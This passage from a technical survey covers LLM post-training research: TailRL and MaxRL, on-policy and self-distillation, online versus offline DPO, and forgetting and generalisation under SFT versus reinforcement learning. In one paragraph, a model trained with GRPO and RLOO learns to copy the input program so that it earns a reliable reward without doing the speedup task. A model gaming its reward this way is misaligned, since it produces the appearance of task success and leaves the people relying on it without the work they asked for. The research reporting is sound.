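MaxRL requires each answer to count as either a success or a failure. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends it to rewards between 0 and 1 by using every possible threshold τ as a cutoff for success. Let p(τ) be the probability that an answer scores above τ. The expected reward equals the average of p(τ) over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The paper's method, TailRL, maximises the average of log p(τ) instead. With a 0/1 reward, p(τ) is the probability of a correct answer at every threshold below 1, so TailRL reduces to MaxRL.

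Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 1, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 as before. All samples clear thresholds below 0.2, half clear those from 0.2 to 0.5, and a fifth clear those above 0.5. For each of these ranges that an answer clears, TailRL adds the width of the range divided by the share of samples that clear it. A gets a weight of 0.2, B gets 0.2 + 0.3/0.5 = 0.8, and C gets 0.8 + 0.5/0.2 = 3.3. C's weight is about 16 times A's, although its reward is only 5 times as large.

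This emphasis matters when a safe, mediocre answer is easy to find. Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to rewrite slow C++ programs. The reward was the speedup for correct programs and zero for incorrect ones. At the start, 74.4% of the model's rewrites were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. With GRPO and RLOO, the model learned to copy the input, which is reliably correct and earns a reward of about 1. With TailRL, it produced more incorrect programs but reached an average reward of 2.92. On test programs, the best of 1,024 attempts with TailRL ran 7.7 times as fast as the original on average, compared with 0.98 times for GRPO.

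The advantage was smaller when good answers were common or when only one attempt counted. In a task that required clicking the right part of a screen, TailRL and RLOO were about equally accurate on single attempts. But TailRL needed only 4 to 8 attempts, depending on model size, to match RLOO's success rate with 1,024 attempts. TailRL assumes that the same answer always gets the same score. If the reward were noisy or came from a model that occasionally overrates bad answers, TailRL could amplify those errors along with the rare successes.

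### One loss for every stage of training

Song and colleagues build on MaxRL in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*. They describe each stage of training by the prompts it uses and the target distribution whose answers the model should imitate:

| Training data | Prompts | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | None | Text from the web and other general sources |
| Midtraining text | None | Curated text, such as worked solutions |
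| Demonstrations (SFT) | Instructions | Demonstrated answers |
| MaxRL | Tasks, equally weighted | The current model's right answers |
| REINFORCE | Tasks, weighted by pass rate | The current model's right answers |

The last two rows differ only in their prompt weights. If one task has a pass rate of 0.5 and another 0.01, REINFORCE gives the easy task 50 times as much weight, while MaxRL weights them equally. But with only N samples per task, the MaxRL weight for a task with pass rate p is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the chance of finding at least one right answer to imitate. For the hard task, this is 0.15 with 16 samples. With one sample, the weight is p for every task, as in REINFORCE.

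The training system assigns a weight to each token's log-likelihood. The weight is 1 for corpus text and demonstrations, 0 for prompts and wrong answers, and one over the measured pass rate for right answers. Because no weight is negative, a trainer can mix all the data in one batch, but the system does not directly penalize wrong answers the way NFT and GRPO do.

Song and colleagues tested this on logic puzzles with a 124-million-parameter model trained from scratch. The pretraining corpus had 20 billion tokens, and the midtraining corpus, which included worked solutions to puzzles, had 510 million. Staged training used pretraining text, midtraining text and reinforcement learning in turn. Unified training mixed the midtraining text into the last part of pretraining and into reinforcement learning. The best unified runs were more accurate than the best staged runs, including on larger puzzles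 than either had trained on. Before reinforcement learning began, they had also kept more of the model's general abilities. But at intermediate compute budgets, staged training was sometimes more accurate.

Results were more mixed for a 0.76-billion-parameter model. Adding up to 5% midtraining text during reinforcement learning on mathematics left accuracy about the same and reduced forgetting, but it lowered accuracy on coding. When all the models then trained on coding, those from unified training were more accurate than the staged one. With 2% midtraining text, REINFORCE was more accurate than MaxRL on mathematics, while MaxRL solved more problems when given several attempts. This fits Zheng's view that the best weighting depends on the measure.

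The main comparisons used MaxRL in both the staged and unified runs, so they measure the benefit of mixing data sources and don't test whether likelihood training can replace reinforcement learning. The runs were small and mostly trained on one reinforcement learning task at a time. No single mixture was best for everything.

Even with the same loss, MaxRL trains on a target that changes as the model learns, whereas a web corpus stays the same. The target is the current model's own right answers, which Song and colleagues hold fixed only while computing each update. In the three-answer example, repeated updates still make B more common relative to C, because the logarithm changes how much weight a prompt gets, not how the updates shift probability among its right answers.

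In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) explains why the reward does not correct this drift. Every model that is always right gets the same expected reward and the same log p, whether it gives one answer or thousands. The natural fixed target is the original model's distribution conditioned on success, which is also the limit of the KL-penalised optimum as the penalty shrinks. But when the network cannot represent that target exactly, penalised training can end up far from it. In Dymetman's example, a weak enough penalty favours a model that is right 98% of the time but gives one answer 88% of the time over a model that is right 93% of the time and nearly preserves the original proportions.

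SFT on right answers from the original model avoids the problem because it minimises forward KL, but it gets few examples from hard prompts. At a pass rate of 0.01, the original model needs about 100 attempts for each right answer. If the target moves with the model instead, each right answer takes fewer attempts as the model improves.

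## On-policy distillation: a teacher's targets on the student's own text

GRPO and MaxRL give every token in an answer the same credit or blame, even though a wrong answer may consist mostly of correct steps. On-policy distillation sets a separate target for each token. The student, the model being trained, writes an answer. A second model, the teacher, computes its own next-token probabilities at every position in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The targets come from outside the student, as in supervised learning, but the student writes the text, as in reinforcement learning.

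### The loss and its policy gradient

At a given position, let p(a) be the student's probability for the next token a, and q(a) the teacher's. The usual loss is the reverse KL,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)),

averaged over the positions in the student's answers. The trainer treats the teacher and the text so far as fixed. Differentiating gives two terms. One is the average of ∇log p over the student's own samples, which is zero, and the other gives the training step:

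−∇KL(p‖q) = E[(log q(a) − log p(a)) ∇log p(a)], with a drawn from p.

This is a policy gradient whose advantage for each token is log π_teacher − log π_student. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves the identity with a baseline, KL(π_student‖π_teacher), added to every advantage so that the average advantage is zero.

Suppose the student gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while the teacher gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The KL is 0.52, and the push on each logit is the student's probability times the centred advantage:

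| Token | Student | Teacher | log q − log p | Centred advantage | Push on logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1.61 | −1.09 | −0.55 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 1.21 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.18 |

The forward KL, which is the ordinary supervised loss with the teacher's probabilities as labels, would push the logits by q − p, or (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1). The two directions are nearly the same here.

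A trainer can sum over the whole vocabulary, as in the table, or use only the token the student wrote. In 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines used only the student's token. According to its *On-Policy Distillation*, this can be a one-line change to a reinforcement learning program that already has a KL penalty, with the teacher replacing the reference model. The company's version also ignores how each token affects the text that follows. Crediting tokens for later log-ratios would be more correct mathematically, but it did not improve results.

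Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL to the optimal policy π*. On-policy distillation replaces π* with an existing model, the teacher, so the loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher, and it does not reward the student for surpassing it. Thinking Machines calls the resulting reward "unhackable" because a low KL always means that the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behaviour. This protects against over-optimisation only to the extent that the teacher's behaviour is good.

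### From DAgger to language models

Ordinary distillation is SFT on text the teacher wrote, so the student never practises continuing from its own mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analysed this problem for tasks such as driving. If a learner errs in a fraction ε of the situations an expert encounters, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps, because one mistake leads to unfamiliar situations where it makes more. If ε is 0.01 and T is 100, it can make 100 mistakes, one at every step.

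Their algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), runs the learner, asks the expert what to do in each situation the learner reached, adds those answers to the dataset and retrains on all of it. The number of mistakes then grows in proportion to T, provided the expert could recover quickly from a single error. In the example, that would be about one mistake plus a constant. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. Each round is ordinary supervised classification, although the learner's own behaviour determines which situations enter the dataset.

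*On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to text, where a teacher can label every token of an answer in one pass. The teacher had about 3 billion parameters and the students had 77 million to 800 million. The students had already gone through SFT, because a teacher's feedback is of little use on incoherent text. Training on their own text improved the students 2.1 times as much as ordinary distillation methods did on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic.

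Agarwal and colleagues treat the source of the text and the divergence as separate decisions. The best divergence depended on the task, and moving from forward to reverse KL made outputs less varied. Their method is a policy gradient when it uses reverse KL, while with forward KL it is close to DAgger, with the teacher's probabilities replacing single expert actions.

In an example from Thinking Machines, a student model was asked how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan. The right answer is zero because they melt, but the student treated the question as arithmetic and got it wrong. Reinforcement learning with a single reward for the whole answer would have penalised all of it. The teacher's probabilities instead penalised the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, and barely penalised the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the text before it. The method thus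 helps with credit assignment, but a token's score measures how likely the teacher is to produce it, not whether it is correct.

### Cost compared with reinforcement learning

The best-known cost figures come from the team behind Qwen3, a family of open models, and Thinking Machines set out to reproduce them.

| Training | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 55.0% | not reported |
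| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| Or then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

In its own run, Thinking Machines fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 400,000 examples, bringing it to 60%, and then raised it to 70% with about 150 steps of on-policy distillation. Continuing ordinary distillation until the model reached 70% would have taken an estimated 9 to 30 times as much compute. The higher figure includes the compute needed to generate the teacher's text. Thinking Machines extrapolated the estimate from a trend and did not run the longer training.

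In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained a base model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched the teacher in under ten steps, with 50 to 100 times less compute. According to Thinking Machines, reinforcement learning spends most of its compute searching for good strategies, which distillation then copies. The saving therefore depends on already having a good teacher, and the experiment does not show that distillation could have found the strategies without one.

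### The same model as its own teacher

*RLCSD* (Pan, Tao and colleagues, 2026) lists several practical drawbacks of external teachers. The trainer needs the teacher's token probabilities, which rules out closed models, and the two models must share a vocabulary. Running a second, usually larger, model also takes memory and time. In January 2026, three teams proposed using the student as its own teacher, with extra information in the prompt. The student first answers the question without this information. The trainer then adds a solution or some feedback to the prompt and recomputes the probabilities of the tokens already written, so the teacher generates no text.

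*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) adds feedback such as an error message, or a successful attempt from the same batch, to the model's prompt. In one example, the model writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." With this feedback in the prompt, the model's probabilities drop mainly where the code sets the end of the range. On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems, the paper's method, SDPO, brought Qwen3-8B to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. SDPO still beat GRPO when the advantages were averaged into one number per answer, so the feedback helped even without token-level credit.

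SDPO also works on a single hard problem, where a pass-or-fail reward gives no signal until the first success. By training on error messages, it needed only a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to reach the same chance of finding a solution. But it needs a stable teacher. When the teacher was the current student, training eventually diverged and accuracy peaked at 36.1%. A teacher frozen at the starting weights gave 48.8%, and slowly updated teachers did slightly better.

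Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, put a worked solution in the teacher's prompt. Qwen3-8B averaged 61.8% across three mathematics competitions before training. Its best average after training was 64.8% with their method, OPSD, compared with 64.0% with GRPO and 59.8% with SFT. OPSD used one answer of 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight answers of up to 16,000 tokens each. The researchers chose forward KL because reverse KL gave little or no improvement. Using the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary worked better than using only those for the sampled tokens, but took more memory.

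Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, put a demonstration in the teacher's prompt. Their method, SDFT, is an alternative to SFT when there is a dataset of good answers but no reward. They trained a model on questions about events that happened after its pretraining. It answered 89% of test questions fully correctly after SDFT and 80% after SFT. On questions that depended on the new facts indirectly, it got 98% right after SDFT and 80% after SFT. It also lost less of its earlier ability with SDFT. But SDFT took about four times as long as SFT, and a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with it, probably because small models make poor use of demonstrations in a prompt. Some students also copied phrases such as "Based on the text...", although their own prompts contained no text to refer to.

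Shenfeld and colleagues interpret the log-ratio of the model's probabilities with and without the demonstration as an implicit reward, much as DPO does with the ratio between the trained and reference models. This makes SDFT a reinforcement learning algorithm if the model with the demonstration behaves like π*, the best policy close to the current one. They tested this condition on a task of choosing the right software tool. Adding the demonstration raised the success rate from 42% to 100%, and the resulting distribution was about half as far from the original model as an SFT model was.

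### The update direction for an ideal teacher

*Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) proved that if that assumption held exactly, three updates would point in the same direction for a single prompt with a 0/1 reward and π* as the teacher: the policy gradient, SFT on samples from π*, and distillation towards π* by reverse KL.

The example with one wrong answer, A, and two right ones, B and C, shows why. With β = 1, π* moves the probabilities from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.27, 0.44, 0.29). The SFT gradient is this change, (−0.23, 0.14, 0.09). For distillation, the log-ratios are −0.62 for A and 0.38 for B and C. Subtracting their average under the student's probabilities, −0.12, gives −0.5 and 0.5. Multiplying by the student's probabilities then gives (−0.25, 0.15, 0.10), which is exactly the policy gradient. The SFT gradient is 0.92 times as long.

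The directions agree because the ratio of π* to the current model takes only two values, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. With graded rewards, distillation still follows the policy gradient, since the log-ratio is a constant plus the reward divided by β. SFT then weights answers by the exponential of the reward, so its gradient generally points in a different direction.

### Tests of real self-teachers

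Adhinarta and colleagues then tested SDPO and OPSD, and found that the teachers in both methods fall well short of this ideal. The original SDPO experiment used the same programming problems for training and testing, holding back only half of each problem's test cases. When Adhinarta and colleagues held back whole problems, GRPO raised accuracy on the unseen ones by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 points for three models, while SDPO lowered it by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points. SDPO learned the training problems faster at first. These results do not affect its use on a single hard problem, where the only aim is to solve that problem.

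For OPSD, they changed the solution in the teacher's prompt. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering, and Zhao and colleagues had switched it on for the teacher and off for the student. With that arrangement, Qwen3-8B had these average scores on the mathematics competitions:

| Solution in the teacher's prompt | Tested with thinking on | Tested with thinking off |
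|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.1 | 19.3 |
| The problem's own solution | 65.0 | 33.1 |
| None | 65.3 | 44.6 |
| Another problem's solution | 65.1 | 33.2 |

The right solution helped no more than a wrong one or none. When the teacher also had thinking switched off, the student scored only 19.5 with thinking off. The student had learned to reason at length in a mode meant for direct answers.

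Adhinarta and colleagues also compared each method's first update with the policy gradient on unseen problems, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and negative for opposing ones. On mathematics with Qwen3-8B, the similarity was 0.12 for GRPO and about −0.16 for every version of OPSD. On programming, it was 0.12 for GRPO and −0.17 for SDPO. The self-distillation gradients barely varied between runs, so noise does not explain the mismatch. But with Olmo 3, OPSD's similarities were slightly positive and too small to distinguish from zero.

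The gradient test is weaker evidence than the accuracy results. It covers only the first step, and it uses unseen problems, although the theorem concerns the training prompt. OPSD also greatly improved answers with thinking off despite a negative score. The study did not test SDFT or teachers that are actually stronger than the student.

One likely reason for the mismatch is that a solution in the prompt raises the probability of text resembling it. An ideal teacher would raise the probabilities of B and C in proportion, but a teacher whose prompt contains B may raise only B's. The solution also changes the teacher's style. Pan and colleagues found that it shifted the log-probabilities of words such as "Wait" and "Therefore" by 0.263 on average, but those of numbers and mathematical symbols by only 0.083. To correct for this, they compute the same shift with a wrong solution presented as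 correct, and subtract it. The difference adjusts the size of GRPO's advantage for each token but cannot reverse its sign, so the answer checker's result still determines whether an answer becomes more or less likely. This method outperformed both GRPO and earlier self-distillation methods on mathematics and logic. Liu and colleagues also add self-distillation to a checked reward, but distil only on answers that score above their group's average.

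### Use in 2026 training recipes

Distillation from a separate teacher is better established. Pan and colleagues list Qwen3, GLM-5, the MiMo series and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it, and report that MiMo-V2-Flash's training combined the teacher's token-level advantages with rewards from an answer checker. Adhinarta and colleagues note that developers also use it to merge several specialist models into one. Training software increasingly offers it as an option within reinforcement learning. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes adding it to a training framework, where users can run it alone or with GRPO or PPO. In a first test with no task reward, a student learned its teacher's shorter reasoning without losing accuracy.

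## Experiments on why reinforcement learning can beat offline training

The methods so far rest on proofs that a supervised loss and a reinforcement learning objective share an optimum, or at least a first step, but the trained models still differ. Preference training usually works better when the model keeps sampling new answers than when it learns from a fixed dataset, and models trained with reinforcement learning often forget less and cope better with changed tasks. The proofs' assumptions must exclude whatever causes these differences, and several teams have tried to isolate it.

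### When RLHF and maximum likelihood agree

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) begin by asking why RLHF can beat offline training when neither its reward model nor its fresh samples add information about what people want. The reward model can at best preserve the information in the comparisons it is trained on, and the samples come from the policy itself.

Their first theorem compares two ways to train a policy from preference comparisons. One fits the policy directly, using each answer's log-probability as its score in the Bradley-Terry model. The other fits a reward model, then trains a policy to maximise expected reward plus the policy's entropy H(π). Both give the same policy if reward models and policies can express the same set of scoring functions and every optimisation reaches its optimum.

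The proof uses the same step as the derivation of π*. Under that assumption, the fitted reward r equals log π′ for some policy π′ that the direct method would also find. Expected reward plus entropy is then −KL(π‖π′), which is largest when π = π′. For example, if the fitted scores of A, B and C are log 0.2, log 0.3 and log 0.5, reinforcement learning recovers the probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

A second theorem adds a reference model and gives the same result for DPO and KL-penalised RLHF, provided the model can represent the optimum. Both theorems hold no matter how few answers the comparisons cover. This is compatible with DPO's coverage problem, because a reward model with the same errors on unseen answers would lead exact reinforcement learning to the same bad policy. There is a similar result for demonstrations in a linear version of SPIN, a method that trains the model to favour each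 demonstration over a fresh sample from the model. The samples' contribution averages to zero, so the expected update is the same as in SFT.

### The summarisation experiments

Swamy and colleagues then designed an experiment as close to the theorems as they could. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the same starting model, human comparisons, settings and optimiser (DPO) for offline and online training. Offline DPO trained on the human comparisons. For online DPO, they fitted a reward model to those comparisons, used it to score 25 sampled summaries per post, and trained on the pair with the highest and lowest scores.

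Online DPO beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 percentage points with GPT-4o as the judge, although the theory predicts a tie. The gap stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the data. A round of online DPO also improved a model that had already been through offline DPO, without any new human feedback. Both methods took the same number of training steps, so extra training does not explain the difference.

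Swamy and colleagues examined the available explanations, including Tang and colleagues' 2024 conclusion that feedback on a model's own samples is intrinsically more useful. The objection is that the reward model learned from the same offline data, and one could in principle compute its optimal policy without sampling. This objection is theoretical, though, and samples might reduce the computation needed even if they add no information, much as extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku easier. To test this possibility, the team nearly tripled the number of prompts for online DPO, but the win rate barely changed.

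Weaker regularisation does not seem to fully explain the gap either, although DPO controls drift only on the answers in its dataset. Both methods here used the same regulariser, and earlier attempts to add a KL penalty on fresh samples had not fully closed the gap. Reward models also did not seem to need more varied data than policies do. Online DPO still improved on offline DPO when the team replaced the human data with comparisons between samples from a single model, labelled by GPT-4o.

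The last existing explanation, from Tajwar and colleagues in 2024, was that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers. The measurements were consistent with this, but reward models also did better on familiar answers. On held-out comparisons of the same kind as the training data, an ordinary reward model predicted preferences best, followed by a policy's log-probabilities and then DPO's implicit reward. The ranking was the same when each was used to pick the best of many new summaries. All three had been trained on the same data, which left open why the ordinary reward model learned more from it.

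### Checking an answer and producing one

The remaining explanation is that checking an answer can be easier to learn than producing one. In a maze, for example, a checker has to learn only that a good path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas a policy has to learn the right direction in every cell. If training tends to find simple functions first, a reward model can learn a simple rule from limited data. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple rule, while offline training searches among all policies.

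Turning a score into a policy is also harder than turning a policy into a score. Taking the logarithm of a policy's token probabilities gives a score for each token. Getting a policy from a score for whole answers requires working out how good every partial answer is, which is the reinforcement learning problem. DPO has to learn the result of that calculation directly from the comparisons.

For summarisation, there is some evidence that checking is the simpler task. A reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at picking the best of several summaries as one of equal size, and a much larger one was no better. The stronger test was to remove the difference and see whether the online advantage disappeared, which Swamy and colleagues did in two ways:

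- They limited summaries to two words. With so little to plan, producing a summary should be about as simple as judging it. Online DPO improved the win rate by about one point at most.
- They scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. A checker then has to know the reference for each post, and anyone who knows it can simply write it out. Online DPO gave no improvement, although another pass of offline DPO gave a slight one, so the score had not reached its ceiling.

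These results also count against the idea that on-policy samples are enough by themselves to beat offline training, because the samples were just as fresh in both tests. They are weaker evidence for the complexity argument. The reward model was not given the reference summaries, so its scores may have been poor in the ROUGE-L test, and online training cannot do better than its labels. The two-word test changed the source of the preferences as well as the length. The hypothesis also predicts that the gap will vanish with enough comparisons, but the dataset was too small to test this.

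The puzzle is different when a program checks the answers, because running a test suite on new code gives information that was not in any dataset. An online method can therefore learn more than an offline one, even if both are perfectly optimised.

### Forgetting and distance from the original model

Fine-tuning a model on a new task often damages its older abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much forgetting SFT and GRPO cause. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. GRPO used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. For the language models, they measured forgetting on six unrelated tests, including general knowledge, instruction following and coding.

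Gentler training makes a model forget less but also learn less, so the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. GRPO improved performance on the new tasks with almost no loss on the old ones. SFT reached similar accuracy only by losing older abilities, most severely in mathematics.

One experiment to find the cause used a task small enough to train to convergence. A network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct answers for a 4. Reinforcement learning can settle on any mixture of the correct answers, while SFT has to copy the mixture in the labels. The old task, which the network had already learned, was recognising items of clothing.

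On this task, the KL divergence from the original model, measured only on the new task, predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96. A single curve fitted to both SFT and reinforcement learning accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the weight changes predicted forgetting much less well, with R² between 0.34 and 0.58. For the language models, the R² for KL was 0.71.

Shenfeld and colleagues also manipulated the distance directly, by working out which always-correct labels would move the digit network least and running SFT on those. This caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting old ones. So the distribution the model learns seems to matter more than the training algorithm.

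One explanation for reinforcement learning's advantage is that it tends to find solutions close to the original model. In the three-answer example, the success-conditioned distribution has a KL of 0.69 from the original model, the lowest possible for a model that is always right. Training on demonstrations in which every answer is C would lead to a KL of 1.61. In the theorem behind this explanation, policy gradients converge to the nearest always-correct policy, but training is idealised as a series of exact projections. Ordinary gradient steps favour B over C, so they only come close to that policy. The theorem also concerns KL(new‖original), while the best predictor of forgetting was KL(original‖new). On the digit task, KL(new‖original) predicted forgetting nearly as well, with an R² of 0.93.

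### On-policy data or negative examples

GRPO differs from SFT both in using the model's own answers and in pushing down wrong ones. *RL's Razor* separates these two features on the chemistry task with four methods:

| | No negative examples | Negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own current answers | REINFORCE with weights 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| Answers from elsewhere | SFT | SimPO, a preference loss similar to DPO |

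REINFORCE with a weight of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, which amounts to SFT on fresh right answers, behaved like GRPO. SimPO behaved like SFT. Negative examples therefore do not explain the difference in forgetting. However, the offline answers were both fixed in advance and written by something other than the model, so the experiment does not show which of these caused the forgetting.

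Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, first circulated in 2025, help to separate the two. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic game called Countdown, then tested them on the other tasks, on mathematics and on two safety datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B, each cell below gives the gain on the target task, followed by the average drop on the others, in percentage points:

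| Target task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

Here the SFT data came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. REINFORCE, which lacks GRPO's advantage estimate, learned less but forgot little. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instruction following.

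The most informative comparison was SFT on the original model's own correct answers, which still caused severe forgetting. Llama-3.2-1B, trained this way on general knowledge, lost 34.6 points on other tasks, more than the 28.9 it lost when trained on the larger model's answers. But when Chen and colleagues collected new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT brought two Qwen models to the same target accuracy with little or no forgetting.

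The simplest version of the KL account doesn't easily explain this result. Correct answers sampled from the original model come from the always-correct distribution nearest to that model, so fitting that distribution exactly should be the safest option. But the experiment made two passes over only five samples per prompt, so the model may have learned those particular answers instead of the distribution. Collecting new answers in each round provides both fresher data and more distinct answers, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

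Chen and colleagues also measured the correlation between KL and forgetting across their models, methods and tasks, and found it was 0.52. Squaring this to compare it with R² gives 0.27, so a straight line would account for about a quarter of the variation, compared with 71% for the curve fitted to the language models in *RL's Razor*. Some of the shortfall may come from pooling tasks with very different KL values, from about 3 for SFT on general knowledge to over 1,000 on Countdown. GRPO had both the smallest KL and the least forgetting in every case, but among the SFT runs, a larger KL often went with less forgetting.

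Both papers therefore support training on answers from the current or a recent version of the model, and both provide evidence against negative examples or an explicit KL penalty being the main cause. The claim that KL on the new task determines forgetting is less certain. In another small experiment, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) found that SFT kept 83% of a model's earlier performance and on-policy distillation kept 95%, although both moved the model almost equally far by a different measure of distance. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a reason to expect exceptions. Staying close to the old model on new prompts protects old abilities only if the new prompts are similar enough to the old ones.

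Theoretical results also depend on each method's target. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that SFT on new data alone eventually removes old behaviour, while KL-penalised reinforcement learning can keep it. But the proof explicitly includes the old behaviour only in the reinforcement learning target. Mixing old examples into the SFT data preserves a corresponding share of that behaviour. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) finds, in a simple classifier, that entirely correct demonstrations can cause forgetting if the model also has to fit their style. This resembles fitting the arbitrary labels in the digit task.

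Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, forgetting began when the new behaviour was far from anything the model already did. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracked individual problems during GRPO training and found that models lost some solutions they could previously produce. Replaying earlier successful answers preserved more of these solutions.

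### "SFT memorises, RL generalises"

The best-known claim about generalisation comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and then changed the rules. In a card game, the model had to make 24 from four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". The table shows accuracy under the new rules, by game for the cards and by step for navigation:

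| Test | Before | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

SFT's performance fell by much more than reinforcement learning's rose. The comparison also changed several things at once. Reinforcement learning started from a model that had already had some SFT, which it needed to produce answers in the right format. It also used PPO with several attempts per problem and written feedback from a checker after each one. One complete procedure beat the other, but the result doesn't show that the loss function was responsible.

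*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) traced the collapse to training prompts that never varied. The experiments used the card game and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. If every training prompt calls the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", a model can ignore the instructions and still get every example right. To check this, the researchers gave models prompts with new names for the moves but scored the answers by the old names. A Qwen model trained by SFT succeeded 93% of the time, which showed that it could still solve the puzzle but was ignoring the new instructions.

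They then varied the names during training and added worked reasoning to the demonstrations. These are the Qwen model's success rates on Sokoban:

| Training | Original puzzle | Moves renamed as digits | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 9% |
| SFT, with reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% |
| SFT, with both | 100% | 98% | 40% |
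| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 10% |

Varied prompts fixed the failure to follow new instructions, and reasoning helped with harder puzzles. But the reasoning came from another Qwen model that the team had first trained on the same tasks with reinforcement learning, so the best SFT results partly depend on reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning baseline was also weak in places, solving only 43% of the original puzzles with Llama. Lin and colleagues report only one version of reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much it would also gain from varied prompts.

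### Choosing the checkpoint

Results also depend on when training stops. In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) tracked accuracy under the card game's changed rules throughout SFT. For an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, it peaked at 17.5% early on and fell to 9.0% by the end, although accuracy under the original rules kept rising. Reinforcement learning from the final checkpoint raised accuracy under the changed rules to 15.4%. On this evidence, reinforcement learning mostly recovered accuracy lost to too much SFT, and stopping SFT at the peak would have done slightly better on the changed rules.

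Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found nearly the opposite pattern with long worked solutions. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems and tested it on other subjects. After one pass through the data, performance outside mathematics had improved only slightly or got worse. After eight passes, accuracy had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on coding and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions. Performance on several tests dipped before it recovered, so testing only an early checkpoint would have made it look as if SFT had led the model to memorise its training data.

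The difference probably comes from the data. Short answers to one card game are easy to memorise, while long solutions take more training to absorb and contain habits, such as checking one's work, that are useful in other tasks. Ren and colleagues found that training on low-quality solutions without long reasoning lowered the coding score to 20.4%, and that weaker models copied the length of the solutions more than the reasoning. Their study varies the data, training length and model, but does not include reinforcement learning under matched conditions. It therefore shows that SFT can generalise, but not that it generalises as well as reinforcement learning.

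### Matching the data

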